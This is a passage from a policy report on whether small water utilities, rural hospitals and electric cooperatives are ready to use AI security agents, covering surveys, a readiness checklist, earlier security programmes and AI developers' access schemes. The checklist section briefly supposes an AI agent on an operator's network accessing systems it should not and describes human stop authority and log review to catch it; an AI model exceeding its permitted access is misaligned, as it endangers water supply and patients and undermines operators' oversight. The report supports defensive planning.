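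WaterISAC began collecting answers for an updated cybersecurity survey in November 2025, according to *Water and Wastewater System Cybersecurity Anonymous Survey* (2025). The American Water Works Association surveyed 2,171 water professionals in September and October 2025. Nearly a quarter of small systems reported little or no ability to put security practices in place, and nearly half of utilities had no established priorities for using AI, according to Smart Cities Dive. The figure for small systems comes from a minority of respondents, because about two-thirds had at least 11 years of experience and worked at systems with more than 10,000 connections, according to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*.

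The EPA Office of Inspector General examined $3.8 billion in extra federal drinking water funds for 2022 and 2023 in its *Evaluation of the Use of Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act Funds* (2026). It could not work out how much the states meant to spend on physical security or cybersecurity, because EPA did not require them to record it. In 2018 Congress also authorised technical help with security for community water systems of every size, but it has not specified any money for that help, according to the Congressional Research Service.

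Healthcare figures are newer but less reliable. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that advises the government, published *On the Edge* (2025) after a task group interviewed executives of resource-constrained providers in 31 states. TechTarget gives the sample size as 42. The executives described outdated systems and trouble adopting protections such as a second proof of identity at login. The council also reports that only 14% of healthcare organisations in general consider their security teams fully staffed, and 30% call them understaffed or severely understaffed.

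*Hospitals at Cybersecurity Crossroads*, Black Book Research's 2025 survey of 187 small and rural hospitals, found that 59% had no round-the-clock monitoring and relied on general IT staff when something went wrong. The firm also reported in 2025 that 73% had inadequate defences, but that figure is harder to use because the hospitals were judging themselves. Security often got less than 4% of the IT budget, according to This Week Health's *Cybersecurity Crisis Looms for Rural Hospitals Amid Funding Cuts*. Black Book is a commercial research firm, and there is little independent work to check its figures against. A study funded in September 2025, described in the Rural Health Research Gateway's *Challenges to Implementing Recommended Cybersecurity Practices at Rural Hospitals*, is meant to fill this gap.

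Hospitals may have better funding prospects than water utilities. MedCity News reports that a federal programme will give states $50 billion for rural health between 2026 and 2030, and that cybersecurity is one of the permitted uses.

The evidence here on electric cooperatives is one experienced official's judgement. David Mussington, who led infrastructure security at CISA until 2024, writes in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that rural cooperatives, small water utilities and regional hospitals lack security teams able to set up and run the most advanced AI tools. He worked directly with such operators but gives no count, and a cooperative with 100,000 customers is likely to be in a very different position from one with 5,000.

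### What inspectors and surveys found

The most quoted figure on water security comes from EPA, which said in May 2024 that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements. The figure partly reflects paperwork, because the violations included missing sections in risk assessments and emergency plans, which the law requires only of systems serving more than 3,300 people. Inspectors also found more serious problems at some plants, such as default passwords, one login shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access. EPA did not say how common these problems were.

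For its *Management Implication Report* (2024), the EPA Office of Inspector General scanned the internet-facing addresses of 1,062 water systems on October 8, 2024. Each system served at least 50,000 people, so the scan covered no small systems. It found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, or 9%, and lower-risk open portals at another 211. The scoring included email security, so a bad score does not necessarily mean that an attacker could reach the pumps. The scan also could not detect a shared password in the control room and might miss an undocumented modem, so a good score is not very reassuring.

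The Water Sector Coordinating Council's 2021 survey found that only 30.5% of utilities had identified all their networked operational technology (OT), and another 22.5% were working on it. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025), an analysis of a 2024 survey of water professionals for the training organisation SANS, found that 71% of facilities had limited or no monitoring of their OT networks. Some 61% had confirmed by testing that they could run the plant by hand, while the other 39% could not or did not know.

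Weak monitoring also makes the incident figures doubtful. In 2021, 78% of utilities reported no OT security incidents in the past year. Some were no doubt right, but a utility that doesn't record connections to its controllers would also report none after a break-in that caused no visible disruption.

The Massachusetts drinking water regulator sent questions to about 1,600 systems in December 2021, and 105 answered, as Hildick-Smith, Bulbul and Celona report in *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity Survey*. Only 35 of the state's roughly 1,300 small systems replied, and a few of those said they used no computers. Small systems were much less likely than larger ones to have a person in charge of security, and somewhat less likely to be able to run everything by hand. Hildick-Smith and colleagues thought the utilities that answered were probably the most interested in cybersecurity,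 so security across the state is likely to be worse than the survey shows.

### A readiness checklist

Whether an operator can use the tool safely depends on seven things, most of which take more time than money. The first is a named person with authority. Hildick-Smith and colleagues call this probably the most fundamental step, and think management skill matters more in this role than security expertise. With an AI agent on the network, that person must be able to stop it at any hour without asking anyone, and to refuse a repair that would put the water supply or a patient at risk. A contractor can advise on both decisions but shouldn't be the only one able to make them.

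That person then needs a current list of devices. Staff can't keep the agent away from the chlorine controller unless they know its address. The list also helps them dismiss findings about equipment they don't own. A small plant usually has fewer devices than a large one but nearly as many kinds, so the work is mostly walking round every site and writing down each device's maker, model, software version, network address and maintainer. This survey would also find the undocumented modems that exposed so many controllers in July.

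Backups and manual operation limit the damage if a test goes wrong. Many operators have backups that nobody has restored, and some discover during an emergency that the file is incomplete or that only a former contractor knows the password. Staff also need to practice manual operation before they have to rely on it. Tisdale told Congress that when ransomware hit the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, in spring 2026, staff kept the water flowing by working manually for several hours. Dozens of water utilities have had to go offline, switch to manual operation or suspend billing in recent years, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026).

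Hildick-Smith and colleagues warn that what staff call manual operation sometimes means pressing buttons on a local panel that contains a PLC and would fail along with it. A drill should therefore include switching off the PLC. The equivalent drill in a hospital is to work from paper charts and phone through laboratory results, preferably on a night shift with whoever is on duty. ASPR (2026), the US health department's preparedness office, points hospitals to guidance on these procedures and to a toolkit for comparing their own security with the department's recommended practices.

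A utility or hospital also needs someone to read its logs. The Volt Typhoon hackers were inside the systems of the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000, for at least nine months before anyone noticed. During an AI test, the person reading the logs must also tell the agent's activity from a real intruder's and notice when the agent accesses systems it shouldn't.

Of the three, monitoring is the easiest for outside bodies to supply. In managed detection and response, a firm watches an operator's systems around the clock and acts on alarms. The Water Watch Center, a partnership of the National Rural Water Association and volunteer hackers, pays firms to provide similar monitoring free to rural water utilities. It was working in 26 states by November, according to Geller (2026) in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*. Federal help may shrink. Hinchman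 notes that the Department of Homeland Security's 2027 budget request for infrastructure assessments and related work is about 58% of the 2026 level.

A vendor contact means a particular engineer at the manufacturer, or at the company that installed the equipment, who will answer on a weekend. Restarting a frozen PLC may require the vendor's software, and only the vendor can say whether a repair will end the support contract.

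The last item is staff hours set aside for repairs. Without them, the operator will have a list of its weaknesses and nobody to fix them, although the test itself is no more likely to stop a pump. The hours should be on the staff schedule before the tool runs, because an emergency such as a burst main could otherwise take up the time.

| Item | What would prove it | Needed before | Can an outside body supply it? |
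|---|---|---|---|
| Named person with authority | A written appointment, with a deputy | Any use of the tool | No |
| Current device list | A list that staff have checked at every site | Any live test | Partly: it can compile the list, but staff must confirm it |
| Tested backups | The date and result of the last restore | Any live test or repair | Mostly, if the operator keeps its own copy |
| Practised manual or paper operation | The date of the last drill and who took part | Any live test | No, though it can help plan the drill |
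| Logs that someone reads | The reader's name and hours | Any live test | Yes |
| Vendor contact | An answered call outside office hours | Any live test or repair to vendor equipment | Partly: it may know whom to call, but the contract is the operator's |
| Hours for repairs | Hours on the staff schedule | Any use of the tool | Partly: contractors can do the work, but staff must approve it |

A live test, meaning any test that sends messages to running equipment, needs all seven. An operator needs only the named person and the repair hours to have a model read saved copies of firewall rules, but should also have a working backup before changing any setting in response to what the model finds.

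None of these surveys asked about all seven items, but they give a rough upper limit, because the share of utilities with everything cannot be larger than the share with the rarest item. About 30% had a full list of their OT in 2021, and 29% had more than limited monitoring in 2024, so at most about three in ten would pass. If the list, the monitoring and the ability to run by hand were unrelated, the share with all three would be 0.305 × 0.29 × 0.61, or about 5%. Well-run utilities tend to have several of these at once, which raises the figure, but requiring the other four items lowers it. The calculation also combines two surveys of different people in different years. The share is probably lower for systems serving 3,300 people or fewer.

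### Three illustrations

The three operators below and the details in the table are invented. They show how the same checklist can lead to quite different answers.

| Item | Town water system: 3,000 people, two plant operators, no IT staff | Hospital: 25 beds, three IT staff | Electric cooperative: 20,000 customers, one security employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Nobody yet | IT manager, but without authority over medical devices | Security employee, with no deputy |
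| Device list | In the operators' heads | Complete for computers, partial for medical devices | Complete for substations and control room |
| Tested backups | The contractor has copies that nobody has restored | Patient records restored last year, other systems untested | Restored last year |
| Manual or paper operation | Practised several times a year | Practised on day shifts only | Crews practise working breakers by hand |
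| Logs | Nobody reads them | Read in office hours | Read in office hours |
| Vendor contact | The contractor's mobile number | Yes for the records system, not for every device | Yes |
| Repair hours per month | 6 | 40 | 25 |

The town is not ready for a live test. With 3,000 people, it is large for a small system but just below the size at which federal law would require a risk assessment. It does have two people who can run the plant by hand, which is the hardest item to buy. The other first steps cost little. The town can appoint the senior operator, spend a couple of days listing the equipment at every site, and ask the contractor for a copy of each controller's program and a demonstration that it restores. An outside service could take over the logs.

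Six hours a month would cover perhaps one or two small repairs, and none when one operator is ill. A report with 60 findings would do this town more harm than good. If the town uses AI now, it should have a model read copies of its modem and firewall settings and report only the most serious problem.

The hospital has much more time. Its 40 hours a month are about a twelfth of what three full-time staff work, and would be enough to check and repair five findings if each takes eight hours on average. The IT manager could have a model start reviewing copies of the login and firewall settings immediately. Testing on the live network should wait, because the manager has no authority to take a patient monitor off a ward and the night staff have never worked from paper. An agreement with the head of nursing and whoever maintains the medical devices would provide that authority, and a night drill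 would show how well the staff can work from paper. The hospital also needs to finish its device list and restore its other backups, and it could buy monitoring for nights and weekends.

The cooperative is closest to ready, and its main weakness is its dependence on one employee. Someone who works 40 hours a week is present for less than a quarter of the week, so an alarm on a Friday night may go unread until Monday. An outside monitoring firm can cover the remaining hours, and an engineer from operations could serve as deputy with the authority to stop a test. One person would still have to supervise the agent, check its findings and arrange the repairs while also doing the cooperative's everyday security work. Before it schedules a test, the cooperative should decide which of those duties someone else will take over.

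## What small operators did with earlier security tools

Government agencies, companies and trade associations have offered small utilities and hospitals free or cheap security help for years, including scans, training, discounted software and network sensors. What operators did with these offers is the best available guide to what they would do with an AI tool.

A programme makes an operator safer only if the operator hears of it, enrols, reads and understands the results, and repairs the problems they report. It can do well at three of these steps and still achieve little. For example, if half of all eligible operators hear of a programme, a fifth of those enrol, three-quarters of those read the results, and half of those make the repairs, fewer than 4% of eligible operators would end up safer (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5). These shares are invented for illustration.

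### CISA's free scanning

CISA scans an organisation's internet-facing systems for known vulnerabilities and configuration errors, then sends a weekly report with recommended fixes. The service is free and requires no installation, so it is a good test of whether small utilities avoid security tools because of price.

Few water utilities seem to have enrolled in CISA's vulnerability scanning service. Zupan (2023), in *Cyber Resilience*, counted 165 enrolled utilities in July 2023, about one in a thousand of the roughly 168,000 drinking water and wastewater systems. According to Hinchman's testimony, a CISA staff member who promoted the service at water industry conferences told auditors that this work had raised enrolment from 130 in December 2022 to 181 in September 2023. Enrolment later rose further, but probably remained a small share of the sector. A CISA report of January 2025 covered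 7,791 organisations from all critical infrastructure sectors that had enrolled by August 2024. Even if all of them had been water systems, they would have made up less than 5% of the sector.

Some utilities had presumably never heard of the service, but that can't be the whole explanation. According to the same audit, people from more than 3,000 water systems had attended EPA's cybersecurity training since late 2021. Yet by March 2024 EPA's contractor had done free security assessments at only 191 systems, and EPA had received only 24 requests from water systems through its online help form in 17 months. Industry officials told the auditors that some operators thought nobody would bother to attack a small or rural system. The July 2026 attacks may have changed some minds. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 systems contacted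 the Water Watch Center in its first few months.

There is less evidence on whether enrolled organisations fixed what CISA found. Zupan says that many utilities had significantly fewer vulnerabilities after the first months of scanning, but gives no figure. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* followed nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022 and found positive trends on two of the agency's recommended practices. Because the group was fixed, new members could not shift the average, but CISA did not compare it with organisations outside the service, which might have improved too. The January 2025 report named healthcare and water among the four sectors where CISA's recommended practices had had the most effect, but again looked only at enrolled organisations. A fact sheet that CISA released in early 2026 to attract more water utilities relies on testimonials, according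 to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet* (2026).

The provider of a free service can also stop offering it. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that CISA's regional staff will stop performing six kinds of free assessment because of workload concerns. The 2027 budget request would also cut the agency's work with outside organisations by about 65%, according to Hinchman. A small utility that plans around a free AI tool runs the same risk of losing it.

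### A training pilot for water utilities

The Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit, ran a two-year pilot with a Washington think tank, using money from Microsoft. It offered water utilities a free course on passwords, software updates, suspicious emails and safe file storage. To finish, a utility had to complete the modules, train its employees, and write security policies and a plan for responding to an attack. The course was meant to take about six weeks, and the institute provided a coach to any utility that wanted one.

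The pilot's organisers hoped to engage up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that 72 began the course and 43 (60%) finished it. Roughly a third of the participants were large systems, although the pilot was not designed for them. Completion rates were similar for utilities of all sizes.

The pilot lost far more utilities before the course began. The institute telephoned more than 1,100 of them, and the calls produced 161 interest forms and only a handful of participants. (The same report elsewhere gives the number of utilities that sent in forms as 113, so the count is uncertain.) Plant operators have good reason to distrust a stranger who calls to offer free cybersecurity help. Trade associations recruited most of the utilities that finished, and over half of their recruits completed the course, compared with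 a third of the others.

The institute also concluded that coaching made a large difference, giving completion rates of 76.7% with a coach and 23.3% without. These figures cannot be right, because 76.7% of the 60 coached utilities is 46, and only 43 utilities finished altogether. The percentages do fit if they are shares of the finishers, 33 of whom would have had a coach and 10 not. In that case, coached utilities finished less often (33 of 60, or 55%) than those that worked alone (10 of 12, or 83%). Even so, the pilot does not show whether coaching helps or harms, because the 12 chose to work alone and were perhaps more confident to begin with.

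It also does not show whether anyone's network became safer. The participating utilities trained 551 employees and contractors, and more than 90% of the 57 people who answered a survey said they understood the basics better. About as many said they were likely to act on what they had learned. When the institute asked what might stop them, 26 named a lack of security staff, 24 a lack of money and 13 a lack of guidance. Most participants needed much longer than six weeks because of staff shortages and scheduling.

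### Microsoft's programme for rural hospitals

Rural hospitals took up free help far more readily than water utilities did. Microsoft started its rural hospital programme in June 2024, with support from two hospital associations. It offers free security assessments, training, discounts of up to 75% and free security updates for older Windows computers. The White House was disappointed with the uptake at one stage, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Few rural hospitals are using free cybersecurity help, White House says*. But *Enhancing cybersecurity for rural health resilience* (2025), by two Microsoft managers, Behncken and Burchfield, reported more than 550 participants. The National Rural Health Association's *700 rural hospitals and counting* (2025) reported more than 780 in December, over a third of all rural hospitals in the United States.

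The discounts probably explain part of the difference. Dahl Memorial, a hospital in a Montana town of about 300 people, saves $36,000 a year through them, so joining helps its budget even if no one reads a security report. The associations also mattered. Laura Kreofsky, Microsoft's programme director, says in the American Hospital Association's *Cyber Strong, AI Ready* that some executives turned down the offer because they distrusted a big technology company promising 75% off, and that the associations brought credibility.

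Many hospitals that joined the programme had not had their security assessed. At about the time Microsoft counted 550 participants, TechTarget reported that more than 375 hospitals had signed up for assessments and 250 assessments were complete. Later, when the programme had more than 700 participants, Kreofsky put the number of assessments at about 430, which is roughly six in ten participants, or about a fifth of all rural hospitals.

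Outside firms assessed each hospital on ten basic areas of security. To pass an area, a hospital had to meet about 75% to 80% of its requirements. In six of the ten areas, fewer than half the hospitals passed. Hospitals did best on requiring a second proof of identity at login, the only area where the pass rate reached 70%. They were weakest on encryption, keeping administrators' accounts separate from everyday ones, and the security they demanded of suppliers.

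Microsoft's figures include only one assessment of these hospitals, so the scores show where the hospitals started but not whether they improved. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, says on the podcast that good tools won't be effective in hospitals that lack the people to set them up. Dahl Memorial installed new security software and started a round-the-clock help desk, but its chief information officer still describes the hospital's security problems as "that mountain that never seems to be going down". Kreofsky wrote the account of Dahl Memorial herself, so it is probably one of the programme's better cases.

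### Network sensors at electric cooperatives

The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) has been developing a sensor called Essence since 2014, with money from the US Department of Energy. NRECA describes it as a "black box" that continuously measures the behaviour of a cooperative's OT and the electricity on its lines. The sensor alerts staff when something looks abnormal, which could be an intruder or a fault.

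During a 100-day federal campaign on power grid security, 52 cooperatives committed to using Essence, bringing the total to 57, according to Daily Energy Insider. NRECA counted 149 users when it began selling Essence commercially, which SecurityWeek dates to February 2023. After nine years of federal support, about one in six of the country's cooperatives used it.

The 149 users served 4.6 million meters, or about 31,000 each. The average user was much larger than a cooperative with 5,000 customers, the kind least likely to have anyone to read the alerts. The public figures count the cooperatives that have Essence, but not the alerts their staff investigated or the intruders they caught. A sensor keeps producing alerts whether or not anyone reads them, so a cooperative can stop reading them and still appear to be in the programme.

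### When a central body does more of the work

One way to avoid low enrolment is to help operators without waiting for them to enrol. In 2025 EPA looked for weaknesses in water systems on its own initiative and found them at 277 systems, including weaknesses in the technology that controls treatment. It then worked with those utilities on fixes, and EPA (2026) says it directly eliminated 350 vulnerabilities. A utility in this programme doesn't have to know that help exists or interpret a long report, because someone contacts it about a particular problem.

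In one year EPA dealt with more water systems than had joined CISA's scanning service by September 2023, but it still reached less than 0.2% of the sector. The figures come from a press release that does not give the total number of vulnerabilities EPA found, so the share it eliminated is unknown. Hinchman also notes that the first version of EPA's plan for the sector included only broad, qualitative measures of success.

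England's National Health Service (NHS) had a stronger reason to centralise. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals and ambulances. The UK's National Audit Office found that the NHS's own computing body had told trusts in March and April to install the update that would have protected them, but not all of them had done so. The government later paid for Microsoft monitoring software on NHS computers, which sends alerts to a national security team. Hospitals don't have to decide whether to enrol, and the national team reads many of the alerts for them. However, local staff still have to install updates, and many medical devices cannot run the monitoring software.

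### Where operators dropped out

| Programme | Eligible | Enrolled | Finished | Measured change in security | Largest known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA scanning, water systems | About 170,000 | 181 (September 2023) | No end point | Improvement on two practices among early members from all sectors | Hearing or enrolling |
| Cyber Readiness Institute pilot | Target of 200, with over 1,100 telephoned | 72 | 43 | None, only a survey of participants | Enrolling |
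| Microsoft's rural hospital programme | About 2,000 | Over 780 (December 2025) | About 430 assessments, at an earlier date | None, only starting scores | Hearing or enrolling |
| Essence sensors | About 900 | 149 (2023) | No end point | None published | Hearing or enrolling |
| EPA's work with water systems, 2025 | About 170,000 | 277 that EPA identified | Unknown | 350 vulnerabilities eliminated | Unknown after EPA made contact |

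In all four voluntary programmes, most operators never got as far as receiving results. Only the training pilot helps much in telling apart operators that never heard of the offer and those that declined it, because the institute telephoned utilities directly and most still did not join. Even there, some calls may never have reached the person who could decide to join.

More operators may drop out at the later steps than it appears, because those steps are harder to observe. An organiser can easily count sign-ups but cannot see whether a busy operator opens the weekly report. Losses at the repair step may also be large. Officials told Congress's auditors that some water operators choose not to install updates they already have because they fear disrupting the plant.

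### Whether the volunteers were better prepared

Operators that volunteer for security help are probably not typical. An organisation that joined CISA's scanning before April 2022 must have had somebody who knew about the service and had time to sign up, and that person might have fixed some of the problems without it. If 60% of enrolled utilities closed a dangerous hole within a year, but 45% would have done so without the scans, the service would account for only 15 of those 60 percentage points. It might also help less at a utility where nobody would have noticed the offer.

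Participants in the training pilot may also have been better protected than average. Several already had security policies, outside vendors or training, and the institute had trouble attracting the smaller systems it wanted. Microsoft's programme could have the opposite bias, because hospitals that join for the discounts may be poorer and less well protected than average. In that case, the starting scores would make rural hospitals in general look worse than they are.

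A fair test would not be hard to arrange. An agency could choose half of its applicants by lot to receive help immediately and help the rest a year later. Scanning both groups before and after that year would show how much the help changed, at least for equipment visible from the internet. Developers about to give AI tools to hundreds of operators could do this at little extra cost, since they probably cannot serve everyone at once.

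### How far the record applies to AI tools

An AI model could help operators most with understanding their results. A conventional report may give a plant operator a product name, a catalogue number and a severity score. A model can explain in ordinary language which machine has the problem, what an attacker could do with it, and whom to call. In the invented example at the start of this section, if every enrolled operator read and understood its results, the share of all operators that end up safer would rise from 3.75% to 5%, but the 90% that never enrolled would not benefit.

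The pilot's survey also suggests that understanding is not the main obstacle. Of the three reasons for not acting, respondents cited lack of guidance least often, half as often as lack of security staff. The staff shortage is partly a shortage of skill, and a model could supply some of what a security employee knows. It is also a shortage of time, and a model cannot replace the hours a technician spends driving to a lift station or waiting for a ward to empty.

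Meanwhile, the number of findings is likely to rise. Corman (2026) told Congress of concerns that AI is rapidly increasing the number of vulnerabilities people find and turn into weapons. The hospital in the earlier example handles five findings a month at eight hours each and receives three new ones, so its backlog shrinks by two a month. If an AI tool cuts the work to six hours per finding, the hospital can handle between six and seven a month. But if the tool also raises the number of new findings to eight a month, the backlog grows by more than one a month.

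CISA's scanner recommends a fix, whereas an AI agent may be able to write the new firewall rule and prepare a test for it. On office computers, that could save more than the two hours assumed here. It would save much less on a PLC whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

Enrolment is the hardest step to predict. The July attacks have made water utilities more interested, and OpenAI has promised money for training and support as well as access. But an AI tool that reviews settings or tests a network requires more from an operator than CISA's scanner, which needs no files or passwords. If a developer only posted an application form for free access, enrolment among small water systems would probably stay below 5% for the first year or two. It might approach the third that Microsoft reached among rural hospitals if a trusted association did the recruiting and operators saved some money on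 existing costs, though hospitals usually have at least one or two IT employees and most small water systems have none.

The Cyber Readiness Institute recommends reaching those systems through people their staff already know. The US Department of Agriculture runs a programme of circuit riders, water specialists who travel between small rural systems to help with operations. The riders told Congress's auditors that utilities increasingly ask them for cybersecurity help too. Free scans and courses leave the repairs to the utility, but a rider could make some of them, such as spending an afternoon closing an exposed connection.

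## Choosing who runs the tool

Operators could share an AI security tool much as several small towns share one skilled person, known as a circuit rider. An intermediary, a body that runs security tools or handles their results for many small operators, would run the tool and explain what it found. An operator can also run the tool with its own staff, or rely on the makers of its equipment to test their own products.

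| | Operator runs it | Intermediary runs it | Vendor runs it on its own products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the skill | The operator's staff | The intermediary's staff, with help from someone who knows the plant | The vendor's engineers |
| Who sees the findings | The operator, and perhaps the model's developer | The intermediary and the operator, and perhaps the developer | The vendor, then customers once there is an update or a warning |
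| Who answers for damage | The operator | Whoever the contract names | The vendor for a faulty update, within the limits of the sales contract |
| What the operator pays | Model usage and many staff hours | A fee, or nothing if a grant covers it, plus some staff hours | Usually nothing extra, apart from the work of installing updates |

Vendors can test their own products and release updates without involving the operator. But Rockwell Automation will not check the firewall rules that a town's contractor wrote, and owners of a discontinued controller like the MicroLogix 1100 cannot expect an update, whatever flaws a model finds. An operator has to choose either its own staff or an intermediary to run the tool on its own network.

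Most of the cost of that choice is paying people. Suppose a security specialist costs $150,000 a year. A utility with a budget of $500,000 can't hire one, but 50 such utilities could share one for $3,000 each. If the specialist works 1,800 hours a year, each utility gets 36 hours, or three a month. That would cover a yearly review and a conversation about the results, but few of the repairs.

Whoever runs the tool, the utility still has to supply water during an outage and the hospital still has to treat its patients. OpenAI also makes customers responsible for keeping their use within the approved scope, so a utility or hospital whose agent accesses another company's network would struggle to blame the developer. If an intermediary runs the tool, the contract determines who pays when a test stops a pump. Announcements of free programmes tend to describe the services but not the liability,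 so the utility or hospital should settle liability in writing before anyone tests equipment that is in use.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

The roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing in April were mainly big technology and finance companies. Manufacturers of operational technology (OT) and their industry groups complained about this in private meetings, according to four people familiar with the discussions cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*. One of the four said the people deciding on access "weren't thinking in those terms", meaning the needs of OT. American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, was among several organisations that discussed Mythos with the White House's cyber office.

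The complaint had some merit, because attackers were disrupting Rockwell controllers that same spring. In Anthropic's defence, utilities also depend on ordinary software, and a flaw in Windows or Linux can expose a control room as well as a bank.

The 150 or so organisations that Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A water system that serves 3,000 people and writes no code has almost no chance of being chosen under these criteria, although its suppliers might be.

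Anthropic did not think 200 partners would be enough, and predicted in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which vets organisations for specific defensive tasks. The program suits organisations with a security team, which most small operators lack.

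### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's programme is open to more kinds of organisation. It grew out of a pilot that began in February, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company launched Daybreak in May and added the Blue and Red tiers on August 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, but it does not break that number down by size or industry. The users it mentions are security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement.

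An individual can apply for Blue, the defensive tier, without an employer. The applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small device used to prove who is logging in. An organisation applies through its OpenAI account administrator and may have to verify that it is a real business and describe its security capabilities.

Only organisations can use Red, the offensive tier. They need separate approval, which they request through an OpenAI account representative, and a single sign-on system that controls every employee's login. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. These requirements are routine for a bank, but a town with two plant operators has probably never set up single sign-on.

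OpenAI's models normally refuse some security requests. Blue reduces these refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several other models, but on newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users face the same restrictions as everyone else. This may not matter much to a small operator, because OpenAI lists general defensive work among the uses of its ordinary models. A utility that wants help reading its firewall rules may not need Daybreak.

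OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells new customers to name one person to run the first task and another to review it. It also advises them to keep that task narrow and to have people check serious findings and repairs. A utility with two employees can fill both roles, but the review is worth little if the reviewer can't tell a good firewall rule from a bad one.

### The $1 billion offer and small hospitals

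OpenAI made its $1 billion commitment on September 3, starting with defenders in the United States. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* says the commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash. OpenAI wants defenders to use it within six months, by early March 2027.

That timetable suits a large organisation better than a small one. The invented town in the earlier example has six repair hours a month, or 36 over the period, however many credits it receives. Operators apply through a form on OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* page, but applying does not guarantee funding, access or a timetable. OpenAI asks applicants not to include vulnerabilities or sensitive details in the form.

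OpenAI's priority list includes water systems, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others with limited security resources. The list does not name hospitals, though the same announcement mentions "health systems" among the defenders the programme should help. A small hospital can still apply as a nonprofit or as an operator of critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that defenders in healthcare will also work with OpenAI.

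A hospital or water utility that belongs to a town or county may have a better route. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised to approve every verified US government entity for Blue at half the usual price. The agreement runs until the end of 2028 and removes the monthly licence fee, normally $15 per user. Government defenders can also request Red, but at full price. A hospital with its own board and budget should ask whether it counts as a government entity before planning around the discount.

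OpenAI had already given direct help to some of the utilities attacked in July, offering them and their states up to $1 million in credits, access and technical assistance. According to the company, teams used this help to review code and settings, confirm findings, and prepare and check fixes while water service continued. This is the closest thing to a field test at water utilities, and it is encouraging. But OpenAI hasn't published how many utilities were involved or how large they were, and its own engineers were available to help.

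### Programmes that share the work

OpenAI's standard terms do not let a trade association use one Daybreak account to serve its members. Customers may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they may not give outsiders access or use the account to provide security services to others. An intermediary must join a separate partner programme. In one version of it, trained staff at the partner operate the model and the customer receives only the results. The partners named in the OpenAI release that Pipeline republished include Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which mostly sell to large companies.

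OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is aimed at smaller organisations. MS-ISAC warns thousands of public bodies, including utilities and public hospitals, about threats and helps them deal with attacks. Over six months, the partners will train a first group of public-sector and water-sector defenders, give them access to Daybreak, and help them check findings and organise repairs. The operators' own staff will therefore run the tool, with expert support. Neither partner has announced the size of the group.

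The Water Watch Center does more of the work itself. DEF CON Franklin, its volunteer group, chose five monitoring firms for water utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. When a firm's software detects a possible attack or vulnerability, the firm alerts the utility and sends a report. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch in August that the utility can then make the repair itself or ask for a volunteer. Volunteers also connect each utility to its monitoring firm. Jake Braun, the project's organiser, said this had turned out to be one of the most expensive steps.

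More than 90% of the country's 50,000 community water systems are small enough to qualify for the free monitoring. About 100 had contacted the centre by late November, roughly 0.2% of those eligible. Contacting the centre does not mean a system is protected yet, and Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026), an AI-powered news summary, reports only that the first systems are being monitored.

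A newer body, the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, also serves electric and gas utilities. Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute are putting $10 million into it (Greig, 2026, *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*). Members get Dragos software that identifies the devices on their network and suggests ways to deal with vulnerabilities. Accenture installs the software and SANS trains the staff, and this support has no time limit.

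The foundation accepts utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue, which the companies say covers 97% of utilities. Perhaps 65,000 community water systems, wastewater systems and electric cooperatives could qualify, but the first phase has 500 places, enough for fewer than 1 in 100. The budget averages $20,000 per place, more than many small utilities spend on security in several years.

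Since the June 2 executive order on AI security tools, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has started two pilots. One of them, Project Watershed 250, began in Texas on August 31 and offers water utilities free security and AI tools for six months. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and the AI developer Reflection AI among the companies involved. GovTech's *Texas Cyber Command Joins Federal Water Sector Cybersecurity Pilot* lists EPA and CISA as federal partners.

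In *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, Texas Cyber Command promises participants assessments and hands-on help with repairs. The repair help is probably more valuable, since small operators find it harder to fix problems than to get a list of them. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants, but the state has not published how many are taking part.

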